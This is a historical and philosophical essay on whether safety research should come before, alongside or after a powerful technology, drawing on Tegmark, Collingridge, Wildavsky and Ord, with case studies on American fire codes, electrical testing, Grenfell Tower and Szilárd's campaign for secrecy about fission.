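# Whether research on safety and social effects should accompany or follow a powerful technology

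## The question and the arguments on each side

Anyone who develops a powerful technology has to decide when to study the harm it could do. Reactor engineers, biologists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made this decision in different ways. Some studied the dangers years before a working device existed, others while they were building it, and many only after an accident. Each choice has drawbacks, because research takes money and skilled people, can delay a beneficial invention, and sometimes produces results too late for anyone to act on them.

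### Terms

Capability work is research and engineering that makes a technology able to do more, such as giving a car a stronger engine. Safety research, such as crash testing, studies how a technology can cause accidents or help someone who means harm, and how to prevent that. Societal-impact research studies a technology's effects on work, law, rights, health and institutions, such as what cars do to town centres and to people who cannot drive. These categories can overlap. Good brakes make a car safer and also let people drive it faster, so a brake engineer does both safety research and capability work.

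Research beforehand is safety or societal-impact research that people do before the technology exists in working form. A parent planning a treehouse does this by working out how much weight the branch will bear before buying any planks. Research alongside takes place during development and first deployment, as when the parent stands on each plank as it goes in and moves any that wobble. Research afterwards begins once the technology is in wide use, often because of an accident, as when the parent examines the edge of the platform after a child has fallen off and adds a railing. The railing is a retrofit, a safety change to something already built.

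None of these timings by itself obliges anyone to stop building. While a neighbour saws the planks, the parent can calculate whether the branch will hold. A gate is a rule that capability work or release stops until the builders meet a stated safety condition, and a moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research or use. Distinguishing gates from research is useful because some of the best-known arguments against early research are, on a close reading, arguments against gates.

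### Tegmark's claim

In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016), Max Tegmark argued for starting safety research early. Tegmark is a cosmologist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He described a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. For most of history, he argued, people could let wisdom lag and learn from their mistakes. They invented fire before fire alarms and extinguishers, and cars before driving schools, seat belts and airbags. He thought this was a bad strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) and future strong AI, which people should get right the first time, "because that might be the only time we'll have".

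He attributed the lag to a bad Nash equilibrium, following Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. In such a situation, nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would gain if all changed together. If he is right, a developer who pays for safety research while competitors do not will fall behind, and early research will tend to need money from sources outside the competition.

The argument for early research assumes that the harm may be too large or lasting for anyone to correct the mistake and try again. It also assumes that somebody can find the right precautions in advance, without an accident to learn from. Tegmark asserted the first premise and more or less took the second for granted. A reader who accepts the first but doubts the second should not conclude that early research is the answer. If nobody can work out the precautions beforehand, and nobody survives to work them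 out afterwards, the sensible conclusion may be not to build the technology.

History is a poor guide to the risk of irrecoverable harm. If a technology had caused the worst kind of harm, nobody would be left to record it, so every recorded case is one that people survived. Even for lesser disasters, the record is hard to interpret. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had produced close calls in the United States but no catastrophe, and whether this was due to luck or partly to deliberate effort. The absence of a catastrophe is consistent with both explanations. Past cases can still show how seriously well-informed people took the possibility of irrecoverable harm at the time, and what they did about it.

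The word "irrecoverable" is also more useful when applied to particular events than to whole technologies. A reactor accident can ruin a district and still leave a country able to redesign its reactors. Tegmark himself wrote that the world has come close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times, and people could still learn from each of those mistakes.

Foresight is much easier to check against the record. We can read what early researchers wrote and check whether they named the hazard that later mattered, whether their remedy worked, and whether the technology's builders adopted it. We can also check the optimistic part of Tegmark's claim, that learning from mistakes worked well enough for fire and cars, for example by counting the deaths in the fires that led to building codes.

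### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) set out the dilemma that now carries his name. As Marvin Croy reconstructs it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but do not know enough about its consequences to justify doing so. Later they know, but as Collingridge wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

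His example was the motor car. In 1908 people could have changed its design or use at little cost, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. These effects are now obvious but hard to reduce quickly.

Collingridge called the later state entrenchment. Investment, habits and other technologies grow up around the new one, so changing it means changing them as well. Genus and Stirling describe one way this happens, which Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand as a precaution and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast comes true. To planners in this circle, continuing to expand always looks like the less serious mistake. Collingridge also listed the features of technologies likely to become entrenched (long lead times, large units, heavy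 capital costs, dependence on special infrastructure) and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

Doing the research while a technology is being developed seems to offer a way out of the dilemma. As a technology develops, people learn more about its effects, but it also becomes harder to change. Research beforehand can therefore inform a technology that is still easy to change, but has little to go on, while research afterwards has more evidence but comes when change is difficult. In between, there may be a period when engineers have a working technology to study and have not yet built an industry on it. Croy calls this slipping between the horns of the dilemma, and argues that predictive power comes in degrees and that most technologies are neither wholly opaque nor already fixed. Some of the literature on responsible innovation that Genus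 and Stirling survey recommends "mid-stream" work for much the same reason.

The Collingridge dilemma makes research alongside development attractive, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be a period when people know enough to correct a technology and can still change it easily. If investment and use grow faster than understanding, the technology will already be hard to change when the first solid findings appear, and the research won't have affected its development. Even if the findings arrive in time, people may not act on them. Collingridge thought that competition and the dogmatism of experts could both keep people from correcting a technology whose faults were visible, and competition is usually fiercest during the period when this research takes place.

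Collingridge himself drew a different lesson. He had little hope for prediction and advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Croy's objection seems like common sense. He argues that corrigibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could judge how much to spend on monitoring it. So even a policy of staying flexible needs some advance research, if only to find out where flexibility is worth paying for.

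The dilemma is also more severe for some hazards than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reports that societies have managed risks better, and with less conflict, where they understood what caused the harm, even when the technology was new. This suggests that early research will probably be most useful where existing science already explains how the harm would occur, and least useful where the harm depends on how millions of people will respond to the technology.

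### The case for waiting

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that demanding advance knowledge makes people less safe.

Wildavsky's *Anticipation versus resilience* contrasts two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation is control by a central mind that tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they appear, and to recover. Trial and error builds resilience because when many people try many small things, some fail, the damage stays local, and everyone else learns where the hazard lies. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book in *Reason*, Walter Olson added that prohibitions do harm by pushing people towards something worse. For example, when nuclear power is blocked, people burn more coal and wood.

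Anticipation also requires people to know a lot in advance. *Risk and Safety*, an article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, lists the nature of the harm, its probability, and a remedy that will not make matters worse. Resilience requires much less prediction because it relies on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can use on problems they never expected.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979. Four days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of American Scientist, Wildavsky (1979) defended his view that a society which refuses risk runs the greatest risk of all. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote. He argued that first models are rarely reliable and that people remove their faults by using them; the steam engine would never have passed a test that required proof of harmlessness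 in advance. He added that small firms cannot afford to rule out one conceivable hazard after another, so such a test leaves the field to a few large organisations, which will all respond in the same way, and probably late, when something unexpected goes wrong.

This is a serious argument, but it depends, as Wildavsky acknowledged, on errors being small enough to survive and becoming visible soon. The harm from asbestos was slow to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in the fibres, typically develops decades after exposure. Its toll runs to hundreds of thousands of deaths, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report on a set of European case histories. Trial and error eventually revealed the danger, but by then asbestos was in buildings everywhere.

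Wildavsky granted in the letter that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond, and that the choice is a matter of balance. He was willing to guard against the most likely and the most dangerous harms. He even wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy supply, because variety lets people recover from a surprise. Collingridge also wanted many small options instead of a few huge ones, so the two nearly agree on this point.

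He consistently attacked the rule "no trials without guarantees against error", which is an extreme kind of gate. Rejecting that rule does not imply that people should avoid studying a hazard while the trials go on. He also quoted the economist Herbert Simon's view that trying to anticipate experience through research is costly and often less reliable than having the experience. This is a reason against doing the research beforehand, but only a weak one against doing it alongside the trials, where it is largely a way of learning more from each trial.

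### Nearsightedness, and Ord's reasons to start anyway

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wanted to reduce existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but he also found a reason for waiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay published with the Global Priorities Project in 2014, he asked how people who share his aim should spread their work over the decades.

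We are nearsighted with respect to time, he wrote. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to make out its shape, its likelihood, or the best way to get a grip on it. He imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe. Afterwards it may turn out that AI was not the greatest risk, or that she worked on the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that policy mattered more. She was not foolish, but she had put herself at the mercy of luck, and with the same hours later on she could have aimed better. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He offered no calculation for the figure. (Owen Cotton-Barratt afterwards built a numerical model of the trade-off.)

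Against this he set four considerations that favour early work:

- Course setting is finding out whether an effort points in the right direction and turning it if it does not. A wrong heading costs more the longer one holds it, so the correction is worth most at the start.
- Self-improvement covers education, influence and better organisation. Somebody who acquires a lasting skill early has more years in which to use it.
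- Growth is work that produces more workers or more money later. Ord suggested that an hour spent on building a movement early might yield a hundred hours of labour in time, though he warned that growing too fast can dilute a movement or make it collapse.
- Serial depth is the number of research steps that people must take one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and more builders will not change that.

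Serial depth is the factor that bears most directly on technical safety research. Suppose a safety problem needs eight results, each depending on the one before and taking eighteen months. Unless researchers can speed up the individual steps, the work will take twelve years however many people do it, and a laboratory that starts five years before it needs the answer will not have it in time. Ord, however, was least sure of this factor. The business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the gain from starting early compared with the loss from working on the wrong problem.

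He concluded that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come first, and most of the direct research later. He allowed exceptions, since some early technical work may be needed to learn whether a risk is credible at all, or to give the subject enough academic standing to attract others. One reader replied that this understated the case for early research, because a field attracts people who like what it already does, whether that is research or only discussing strategy. The reply is persuasive, and it weakens the contrast between direct work and growth on which the advice depends.

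The advice also depends on how far away the technology is. Ord assumed that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for an even chance of such AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. If the technology is closer than that, nearsightedness matters less and serial depth becomes a constraint. His argument is therefore strongest against early research on a distant technology. It gives little reason to delay work on a system that engineers are already testing, because they can observe it directly.

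### The order of technologies

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an idea he called differential technological development. In the Oxford working paper *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues explain that one technology can lower the risk from another or replace it with something milder, and they give governments' preference for low-emission energy as an example. They think the approach is especially promising for synthetic biology and AI. On this view, safety research should be sped up relative to capability work, and how far ahead it is matters more than when it is done. The difficulty is that a protective technology may develop out of the dangerous one, in which case delaying the dangerous technology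 would also delay the protection.

### What to ask of each case

These arguments do not settle the question in general, because each depends on conditions that a given technology may or may not meet. The European Environment Agency examined past cases in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a set of case studies of environmental and health hazards. Contributors had to date the early warnings, analyse how people used or ignored them, and describe the resulting costs and benefits. According to edie, the agency asked them to judge decisions by the spirit of the times and not by hindsight. The agency also looked for false alarms, cases where a precaution had proved unnecessary, and found none strong enough to include.

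Disasters leave better records than needless precautions do. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the collection, Maynard remarked that nobody knows how often regulators get things right. Ten cases from fire protection, nuclear technology, biology and AI are not a random sample. They can show that a given timing has worked or failed, and how, but not how often.

Each case raises four questions. The first is when someone first stated the hazard and when research on it began, because the gap shows whether people failed to foresee the hazard or foresaw it and failed to act. The second is who paid for the research, because early research can entrench an error when one expert or funder dominates a subject. Genus and Stirling cite Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. The third is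 whether the results changed the technology's design. The fourth is what harm or loss the timing caused, including harm to people whom late research failed to protect and any expense, delay and lost benefits that early research brought.

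## Fire codes written after disasters

Fire was Tegmark's first example of a danger that people could reasonably learn about from their mistakes, and American building codes show how that learning went. Between 1903 and 1942, fires in a theatre, a school, a factory and a nightclub killed about 1,400 people. After each fire, lawmakers or standards committees wrote new rules about how people get out of a building. In at least three of the four cases, though, somebody had already described or outlawed the fatal defect, and people died because nobody applied what engineers had learned from earlier accidents.

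### Theatres

On 30 December 1903, a stage light set fire to a drapery at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago during a holiday matinee full of women and children. The theatre was five weeks old and had been advertised as "absolutely fireproof". The building survived almost undamaged, but the fire killed 602 people, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Iroquois Theater Disaster Killed Hundreds and Changed Fire Safety Forever*. Curtains hid most of the exits. Staff had locked metal gates across the stairways to keep people with cheap tickets from moving down to better seats, and many who reached a door could not work its unfamiliar lock.

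A Chicago manufacturer who had lost two nieces hired John Freeman, an engineer who specialised in factory fire protection, to find out how to prevent another such fire. In *On the Safeguarding of Life in Theaters*, Freeman (1906) traced most of the deaths to smoke. The hanging scenery was ablaze within about two minutes. Actors escaping through a rear door let in a rush of air, and the roof vents were blocked, so flame and smoke poured under the arch at the front of the stage and into the top of the auditorium. About 70 per cent of the people in the gallery died, most of them within five minutes of the first flame, while no more than seven people died on the main floor.

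Freeman showed that the same sequence had already killed about 300 people in Brooklyn in 1876, 450 in Vienna in 1881 and 200 in Exeter in 1887. A German engineer, August Foelsch, had been collecting statistics on theatre fires since 1869. An inexpensive vent above the stage would probably have prevented the suffocation in all four theatres, provided it opened at once and had a tenth to an eighth of the stage's area. Two years after the Iroquois fire, fewer than one theatre in ten had such a vent.

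Chicago's politicians wanted rules at once, but a careful study took two years. Within days the city had closed every theatre for inspection, and within weeks the council had passed an ordinance on aisles, exits, exit lights and overcrowding. Some of it was wrong. The ordinance called for treating scenery with a fireproofing solution, which Freeman found to be of doubtful value in practice. The old law had required automatic sprinklers over the stage, although no theatre had ever installed them, and the aldermen dropped the requirement because managers feared that a sprinkler going off by accident would start a panic. Freeman counted sprinklers among the three great safeguards, so on this point Chicago's law was weaker after the disaster than before.

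Carl Prinzler, a hardware salesman who had planned to be at the matinee, developed the panic bar with his colleagues. It keeps a door shut to people outside but lets anyone inside open it by pushing. Theatre managers had locked doors to keep out people without tickets, and the panic bar let them do that without trapping the audience.

### Schools and factories

On 4 March 1908 a fire at Lakeview Elementary School in Collinwood, Ohio, killed 172 children and two teachers. The inquest found that the outer doors opened outward, as the law required, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Collinwood School Fire*. The children had become wedged on the stairs behind a set of narrower inner doors. *Fire Protection in Public Schools*, a pamphlet from the Russell Sage Foundation, an American charity, adds that one half of the double doors was bolted. The first reports had said that the doors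 opened inward and that the crush of children had held them shut, an account people still repeat, including Ganssle (2004) in *Fire Code for Software*.

Collinwood therefore differs from the other three fires. The school had obeyed the best-known rule about exits, and the children died because of a feature that the rule did not cover. Schools across the country had inspections afterwards, and some states passed stricter laws. But the foundation mapped school fire laws as they stood in 1912, four years after the fire, and found that some states still had poor ones or none. It warned that the tragedy could happen again in any state.

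A fire on 25 March 1911 in the Triangle shirtwaist factory, on the upper floors of the Asch Building in New York, killed 146 people, according to Young Architect Academy's *Building Code History*. All the doors opened inward, because the architect had said that the landings were too narrow for doors that opened outward. The law required employers to keep factory doors unlocked during the working day, but Triangle's were usually locked to stop workers from taking breaks or stealing material, according to iDigHardware, a website about doors and locks. Nobody had removed the rags from the factory floors for about two months. The owners of the building had not installed better equipment that was already on the market, according to iDigHardware's *Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Tragedy* (2019).

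New York State's new factory law came two years later, in 1913, and limited the number of people on each upper floor to what the stairs could hold. *Fire Protection History-Part 90* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a report that explains the calculation. A person takes up about 22 inches of width and needs every other step, so between two floors of ordinary height each 22 inches of stair width holds about 14 people. A new building with one 44-inch staircase could therefore have 28 people on each upper floor. All of them could stand in the stairwell at once, even if nobody on the stairs could move. Automatic sprinklers raised the limit by half. The owner of an old building could comply without rebuilding by employing fewer people on each floor.

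A committee on safety to life, which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) had created in June 1913, wrote the report. Insurers' engineers were prominent in the association, which had existed for almost twenty years. Its founding purposes put the protection of life before property, yet the forms members used to report fires had never included a space for the number of dead and injured. The committee looked at state and city laws on exits and found all but a very few "exceedingly deficient".

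### The Cocoanut Grove

The committee's work led to the NFPA's Building Exits Code of 1927. A private association's code has no legal force until a city or state adopts it, and few did so until another disaster. On 28 November 1942 a fire killed 492 people at the Cocoanut Grove, a nightclub in Boston. Nearly 1,000 people had a single revolving door as their main way out, according to Fire Engineering's *Flammable Decorations, Lack of Exits Create Tragedy at Cocoanut Grove*, and witnesses testified that other doors were locked and barred. EBSCO recounts that a new lounge had opened eight days earlier without the building inspector's approval, and that its door swung inward.

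Officials responded by classing nightclubs and restaurants as places of public assembly, which brought them under stricter rules. FireRescue1 lists outward-opening doors, lit exit signs and emergency lighting among the changes. A revolving door now needs ordinary doors beside it and wings that collapse under pressure. American cities also began to adopt the exits code, then fifteen years old, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Assembly occupancy fires that wrote NFPA 101* explains. But the NFPA had written the code for building contractors, and its wording did not work as law, so the association spent years revising it, starting in 1948, according to the article *Life Safety Code*. Federal rules on workplace exits came from the 1970 edition, as NOAA's *Means of Egress* notes, 59 years after the Triangle fire.

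People continued to die in fires because of unsafe doors. Ganssle reports that a 1981 fire in a Dublin disco killed 48 people because somebody had chained the panic bars shut. He also reports that 97 people died in the 1986 fire at the DuPont Plaza hotel in Puerto Rico, and that rescuers found 55 of them at a door that opened inward.

Officials sometimes knew about a building's defects before it burned. Plan reviewers had noted that the largest room of the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky had too few exits, but the owner got permission to open and never added more. The fire there in 1977 killed 164 people, 99 of them in that room, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer. Afterwards the NFPA required fire alarms in new and existing venues for more than 300 people, but required sprinklers only in new ones. The Station, a nightclub in Rhode Island, had an alarm but no sprinklers when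 a fire killed 100 people there in 2003. Its owners had also lined the stage area with fast-burning foam, and nobody had enforced the existing rules on wall linings.

### Electrical wiring

Electric light spread through American cities in the 1880s. People welcomed it as safer than candles and oil lamps, but fire insurers began losing heavily on buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected a wave of arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the fires to exposed wires and badly made appliances. Crawford's *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* quotes an insurance executive who remembered how his industry had learned to handle petroleum, another new product that had caused great fires. He proposed writing rules at once from what little insurers knew and improving them as experiments continued.

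Research on electrical safety accompanied the spread of electricity. Insurers sponsored a testing organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), while most buildings still had no electricity. In 1897, fifteen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York, insurers, engineers and architects agreed on a National Electrical Code, which replaced several competing sets of rules.

UL's engineers bent and stretched wire, measured its insulation and soaked it in water to see whether current leaked out. They also tested appliances for misuse, such as "mischievous boys" poking small objects into a machine. One toaster, which its maker planned to sell for ten cents, was in flames within six minutes when the engineers switched it on over a pine board. They bought products in shops, in case manufacturers had sent them unusually good samples, and inspected hundreds of factories. By 1923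 UL had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling over half a billion items a year, but these figures do not measure how many fires the testing prevented.

The money came from insurers, who lost money in each fire. An insurer sets its premiums according to the risk it expects, so a hazard it doesn't know about costs it money. No single company had much reason to pay for a laboratory whose findings would help its rivals equally, but all of them could gain by sharing the cost. Once buyers trusted the UL label, they would pay more for products that carried it, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests themselves. The insurers had escaped the bad equilibrium that Tegmark described, in which whoever pays for safety falls behind.

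Insurers did not do the same for theatres. When Freeman asked the president of a large insurance company why, he replied that as an underwriter "I charge for the hazard as I find it". Theatres paid high premiums, and the business was profitable. An insurer that understands a risk well enough to price it can make money without reducing the risk. Insurers also paid mainly for damaged property, so their losses from the Iroquois fire were fairly small, even though it was one of the worst disasters in American history.

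Factories had better fire protection because their owners also owned the insurers. New England mill owners had formed mutual companies that offered much lower rates to mills built to a safer standard, so the savings from fewer fires went back to the people who paid for the precautions. Freeman estimated that fire protection in theatres was ten to twenty years behind that of the best factories. An insurer is therefore likely to fund safety research when an unexpected hazard causes damage it has to pay for, but it has no such reason when a hazard causes deaths that cost it nothing.

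### Fire research after 1968

Until the 1960s, most fire rules in the United States came from studying particular disasters. In 1968 Congress set up a national commission to study the whole problem, including house fires that kill one or two people at a time. The commission's report, *America Burning* (1973), found that the United States had the highest rates of death and property loss from fire of any major industrial country. A 1974 Act created a national academy for firefighters, a federal centre for fire research, and what is now the United States Fire Administration.

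By then, public funding had already begun to produce results. At Harvard, Howard Emmons used federal grants from the National Science Foundation to study how fires behave inside buildings. He and his students produced the first mathematical models of such fires, according to the National Research Council's *Making the Nation Safe from Fire* (2003). With these models, engineers could begin to predict how a fire would develop in a building that had never burned.

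*A Review of Sociological Issues in Fire Safety Regulation* (Spinardi, Bisby and Torero, 2016) reports that home fire deaths in the United States fell 54 per cent, from a peak of 6,015 in 1978 to 2,745 in 2014, while the population grew. In Britain, the share of households with a smoke alarm rose from 8 per cent in 1988 to 88 per cent in 2011, and fire deaths fell from 967 in 1985–86 to 322 in 2013–14. In 2013–14, there were 4 deaths per 1,000 British fires detected by an alarm and 8 per 1,000 fires that were not.

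Smoke alarms probably explain a good part of this, but the comparison is imperfect because households with working alarms may be more careful or better off than those without, and poverty is associated with higher rates of fire. People's habits also changed. In Britain, fires from pans of hot fat fell by more than three-quarters in the ten years to 2011–12, partly because people started cooking chips in the oven.

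The fall is also hard to credit to the research programme that *America Burning* proposed, because the government did not provide the extra $26 million a year that the commission requested for fire research. The National Science Foundation's programme ended in 1977. By 2002 its successor was giving out $1.4 million a year, 85 per cent less than in 1973 after adjusting for inflation, according to the National Academies. In their summary, the Academies attribute the drop in home deaths mainly to the affordable smoke detector. People could install detectors in existing houses, and these seem to have done more to reduce deaths than any code for new buildings.

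### Grenfell Tower

The National Research Council also warned in 2003 that fire tests and standards were "developing without a science base". Plastics were a particular worry because researchers understood little about the smoke they produce or how they melt and drip in a fire. Meanwhile, several countries were moving from fixed rules, such as a minimum width for stairs, to codes that let engineers show by calculation that a design is safe enough. Spinardi and colleagues doubted that everyone who applied fire tests knew the tests' limits, especially when a building differed from the original test conditions.

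On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between thin aluminium sheets. The public inquiry reported in 2024 that such panels had burned violently in a test done for the government in 2001. Officials had neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise flats at the end of 2018, 17 years after the test.

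Grenfell suggests that codes still trail new materials. Manufacturers began selling the panels before anyone had tested them thoroughly at full scale, which was a failure of research. After 2001 the research existed, but officials did not use it. This later delay resembles the one in Chicago before 1903, when engineers had understood theatre fires for years.

### When learning from accidents works

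Research after disasters did make buildings safer, because most fires are local and their harm is visible. The Iroquois Theatre fire killed a third of the audience, but Chicago could still close its other theatres the same week. Freeman could question survivors and walk through the wreck, and the cause was rarely in doubt for long. This kind of study misses slow harms like that of asbestos. When Freeman examined the asbestos curtains that theatres used as fire barriers, he judged them only by how long they withstood heat and flame.

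Similar fires also recur, which makes their causes easier to identify. A single disaster might have had a dozen causes, but by comparing four, Freeman could separate trapped smoke and crowded galleries from circumstances particular to one fire. Many of the remedies were cheap to apply to existing buildings, since an owner can rehang a door, fit a panic bar or let fewer people in. When the fix is expensive, such as installing sprinklers in old nightclubs or replacing cladding on finished towers, rule-makers tend to exempt existing buildings or owners take years to comply, and people keep using the buildings in the meantime.

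Wildavsky's case for trial and error fits these conditions well, but the four fires show that people learn from an error only if they hear about it and have some reason to act. Fires in Brooklyn, Vienna and Exeter had killed about 950 people before the Iroquois opened, and its owners had a financial interest in opening before the holidays. Engineers had written down the lessons of the earlier fires, but they were not applied because no inspector could keep the building shut and no insurer would bear the loss.

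The first of the conditions can also disappear as a technology grows. In 1914 the NFPA's committee pointed out that thousands of people now worked in office towers with narrow stairs and open lift shafts, and that a fast fire in one of them could be far worse than the Iroquois Theatre fire. No such fire had happened yet, but the committee inferred the danger from smaller fires and recommended enclosing the shafts.

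## Warnings and calculations before the first atomic bomb

Physicists who worried about atomic bombs before 1945 had no small atomic explosions to study, whereas the engineers who worried about office towers in 1914 could reason from smaller fires. The physicists relied on theory, laboratory measurements and their sense of how governments behave. Leó Szilárd tried to keep the bomb from Nazi Germany before anyone knew how to make one. Others calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and a group in Chicago predicted an arms race.

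### Szilárd's patent

Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany for England in 1933. That autumn he thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nuclei of atoms. If a neutron struck a nucleus and made it release two neutrons, those two could strike other nuclei and release four, and so on. The reaction could release a huge amount of energy very quickly.

Szilárd took out a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep it secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he warned officials of a small but real chance of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected little support, because many people would think it "premature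 to take some action until it will be too late". Collingridge's 1980 book described the same problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma.

Britain's leading physicists thought Szilárd's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the version he had in mind. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, why so few people had listened to Szilárd. Wellerstein replied that the patent assumed a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody had observed. Szilárd also planned to start his search with the wrong elements. Wellerstein called him half crank and half visionary, and thought he had filed the patent mainly to get the British authorities to fund the research, but they did not fund it.

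On 21 December 1938 Szilárd wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Szilárd heard the news in January and reinstated the patent. He had been right about the danger for five years but had pursued the wrong mechanism, much like the researcher in Ord's essay on nearsightedness. Wellerstein thinks those years still prepared him better than anyone else to see what fission meant. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, he wrote at once that it might lead to large-scale energy and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs".

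### The campaign for secrecy

By then Szilárd was in New York. He wanted physicists to keep quiet about whether fission releases neutrons, since a chain reaction depends on them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilárd recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilárd thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

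Szilárd had no job, and no institution paid for his first experiment, so he borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn found in one afternoon at Columbia that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi's group soon found the same. Both groups sent papers to *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to delay publishing them.

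Szilárd and his friends then proposed a scheme that would protect scientists' credit for their discoveries. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they were harmless. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it. A competing group in Washington promised to withhold its results.

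The scheme still needed the cooperation of Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had already published that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. Weart lists the group's reasons for refusing to withhold the rest. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away and industrial power much closer, and they feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke the agreement. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the margins of American physics. They had also seen a news release that wrongly suggested the Washington group had already published the same discovery. In early April they cabled that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late".

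Their next paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true average is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Joliot-Curie's position resembled Tegmark's bad equilibrium, because any group that kept quiet alone would lose to those that published.

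### What the secrecy achieved

The second attempt to keep fission research out of print was more successful. In early 1940 Szilárd withheld his paper on how to build a reactor, and Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors would make a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium without noticing the connection, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks, without any government order, the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

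One of the withheld results was Fermi's measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. It showed that carbon could serve as the moderator a reactor needs, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists later decided that carbon was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

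*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. It recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data. Both sides had used a wrong value for how the carbon in graphite scatters neutrons, which put their absorption figures out by about 20 per cent. But the German graphite really was worse. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 parts for the best American graphite. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum coke, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. The Germans were therefore right to reject the graphite they had. They might have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth looking for, but they would have had trouble making it.

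In 2015 Katja Grace assessed Szilárd's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and warns that nobody had independently checked them. She found that several of Szilárd's predictions were right and important, but that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His campaign against publication was more successful and probably slowed the German project somewhat, although it fell far behind for other reasons.

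The summary also states that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The claim is too strong if it means programmes to build bombs. Weart describes official research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. According to Wellerstein, the American bomb-building programme did not begin until late 1942.

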